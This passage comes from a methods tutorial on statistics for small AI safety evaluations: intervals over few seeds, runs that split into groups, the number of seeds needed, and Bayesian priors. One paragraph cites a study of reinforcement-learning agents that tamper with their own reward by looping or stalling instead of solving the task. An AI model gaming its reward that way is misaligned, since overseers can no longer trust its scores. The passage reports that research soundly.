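For the runs at 12%, 15% and 21%, calculating the prediction interval on the log-odds and converting back to rates changes it from −6.8% to 38.8% into 3.4% to 49.7%. The new interval contains only possible rates, but it assumes that the log-odds are normally distributed, and three runs cannot confirm that any more than they could for the rates. The same method changes the t interval from 4.6–27.4% to 7.4–30.0%. This new t interval is for the median run, because converting an average of log-odds back to a rate does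 not give the average rate.

Log-odds are undefined for a score of exactly 0%. A team with such a run should give the counts, for example "0 of 200", so readers can see how rare a failure the test could have detected.

A measure can also look more stable than it is when its scores are at a limit. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) describes a model fine-tuned to reason in Greek with three different seeds. Essentially all of its reasoning was in Greek each time (1.00, 1.00 and 1.00), but the paper notes that low variance is partly automatic for a measure at its maximum. It offers the length of the reasoning, which was 132, 148 and 152 words, as better evidence of stability because length has no such ceiling.

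### Runs that split into two groups

Other results from the same three seeds varied widely. The *fallback rate* is the share of answers in which the model left out the final line requested in the prompt.

| Seed | Average score | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 3% |

The fallback rate has a mean of 18% and an s of 20 points, so "18 ± 20" would extend below zero. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 gives 18 ± 17, which stays above zero but doesn't describe the runs any better. None of the three models had a rate near 18%. Two mostly followed the instruction, and the third ignored it in two answers out of five.

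The average scores have the same pattern, with two runs near 76% and one far below. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this more as an occasional failure, in roughly one run in three, than as ordinary variation. The scores alone give some support for this. If three scores come from one normal distribution, two of them will lie this close together relative to the full range only about 4% of the time. But the 4% is weaker evidence if someone calculates it after noticing the pattern. The fallback rate is more persuasive because it shows something specific that went wrong in the low run.

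With so few runs, the failure rate is almost unknown. If one of three runs fails, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure probability is 1% to 91%.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculated how many seeds they would have needed to compare training recipes. Their formula for the number of seeds per recipe is

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

where Δ is the true difference between the recipes. The two constants give a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With their estimate of 4.4 points for σ, they needed about 11 seeds per recipe for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could afford neither.

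The chi-square interval for σ is 2.3 to 27.7 points. With those limits, the formula gives 3 or 406 seeds instead of 11. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 would have given 7. The formula and the interval also assume normally distributed scores, which is doubtful if the runs form two groups.

Larger experiments have found such groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models from hundreds of seeds on addition and counting. At many model sizes, the runs formed one cluster that could handle problems longer than those in training and another that could not.

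They found the same thing in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its final layers at random with 80 different seeds and trained it further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the models split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With 5% MMLU, most models were in the low group, and with more than 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or higher.

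Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they repeated the analysis with the model's loss, which varies continuously. The groups are therefore probably not a result of scoring each answer as either right or wrong.

For such a procedure, they suggest reporting both the share of runs that succeed and the average score of the successful runs. For addition, they counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 20%. An overall mean can rise because more runs succeed or because the successful ones improve, and the mean alone can't distinguish the two.

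Safety teams can adapt this by reporting how many runs exceeded a stated harmful-response rate. They need to choose that rate before they see the scores. Otherwise, someone could drop the third run of the Greek experiment and report "two successful runs, 76.3 ± 0.1", which looks very precise only because the third run is missing.

Plotting or labelling every run avoids the problem. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) plots the final result of all 50 seeds because a mean could hide different outcomes. For one method on a simulated gene-therapy task, the plot shows a dense cluster of low results and a broad range of higher ones. In 16 of the 50 runs, the agent completed a key step at most 15% of the time.

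*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies agents that can tamper with their own reward. It labels each seed's result by whether the agent solved the task, repeatedly collected reward by going in circles, or drew the task out. Two agents with similar scores can behave differently, and that difference may matter more for safety than the score. The labels need careful interpretation because, when tampering was possible, the researchers assigned them by a mechanical rule and did not count them as evidence that the agent was farming rewards.

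Ten runs may still miss a rare group of bad runs. If one run in ten fails badly, ten independent runs will include no such failure 35% of the time. A team would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Bayesian multilevel models

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values were plausible beforehand. The result is a *posterior* distribution, from which a researcher can read probabilities directly. In principle, this suits small samples because the prior can add information that a few runs don't provide.

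*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes such a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It uses *multilevel models*, which represent nested data, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within subjects. The model moves each group's estimate part of the way towards the average of the others, and further when the group has little data. It works with counts of successes and failures and converts them to log-odds, so it cannot produce a rate below 0% or above 100%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

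The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken a similar approach. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) apply multilevel models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, multilevel models often give narrower intervals than simple averages but need more assumptions. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question.

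Both frameworks focus on questions and repeated answers from finished models, not on repeated training. A safety team could add the training run as another level. In the invented example, each run would have its own underlying log-odds of a harmful response, which would vary around the procedure's average with an unknown standard deviation. This statistical model would separate training variability from evaluation noise in one step, without negative variance estimates. With only three runs, though, the estimate of that standard deviation would depend heavily on the prior.

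Gelman's *Comment on Article by Browne and Draper* (2006) shows how much the choice of prior can matter when there are few groups, using data on coaching programmes in eight schools. A flat prior on the standard deviation between schools, which treats every value as equally plausible, worked well with all eight. With only the first three, it gave the posterior a long tail of unreasonably high values. Gelman suggested a *half-Cauchy* prior instead, which is fairly flat over plausible values and falls off gradually beyond a scale the researcher sets.

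The same thing happens with the three invented runs, if one treats their scores as exact and uses a flat prior for the mean.

| Prior for σ | 95% posterior interval for σ |
|---|---|
| Flat in σ | 2.9 to 207 points |
| Flat in the logarithm of σ | 2.4 to 28.8 points |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 5 points | 2.4 to 18 points |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 10 points | 2.6 to 23 points |

The first interval includes impossible values, since scores between 0% and 100% cannot have a standard deviation above 50 points. The second is identical to the chi-square interval. The half-Cauchy priors cut off much of the upper tail, at a point that depends on their scale. A team could base the scale on a pooled variance from earlier, similar experiments. It should report the scale and show how the result changes with a different one.

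Posterior probabilities are useful when a decision depends on a limit. Luettgau and colleagues ask why, with a 25% threshold, 24.9% should count as harmless and 25.1% as risky. With the prior that matches the chi-square interval, there is about a 4% probability that the invented procedure's true mean exceeds 25%, and about a 12% probability that its next run will. Replacing the t distribution with a normal one would lower the 12% to 4%, and dividing by n instead of n − 1 would lower it to 9%.

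*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a tool that uses conventional confidence intervals, rather than Bayesian methods, for small AI evaluations. Its developers acknowledge that Bayesian methods offer more principled inference in small studies and consider a Bayesian version a promising next step. For a paper with three runs and no relevant earlier data, the t interval has the advantage that readers can check it with a pocket calculator.

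### A sample results sentence

A report on a few runs has room for the scores, s and one interval. The interval for the mean suits a paper that compares training procedures, while a prediction interval suits a claim about the next model someone trains. With only two runs, or with runs that clearly split into groups, the scores should stand without an interval. A team that follows the NeurIPS checklist already has to state most of the remaining details, apart from the divisor. For the three invented runs, the result could read:

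> We fine-tuned the same pretrained model three times, changing only the training seed, which set the initial adapter weights and the data order. On the same 200 prompts, the harmful-response rates were 12%, 15% and 21% (n = 3, mean 16%, standard deviation 4.6 points with divisor n − 1). The 95% t interval for the mean over training seeds on these prompts is 4.6% to 27.4%, assuming independent, normally distributed scores.
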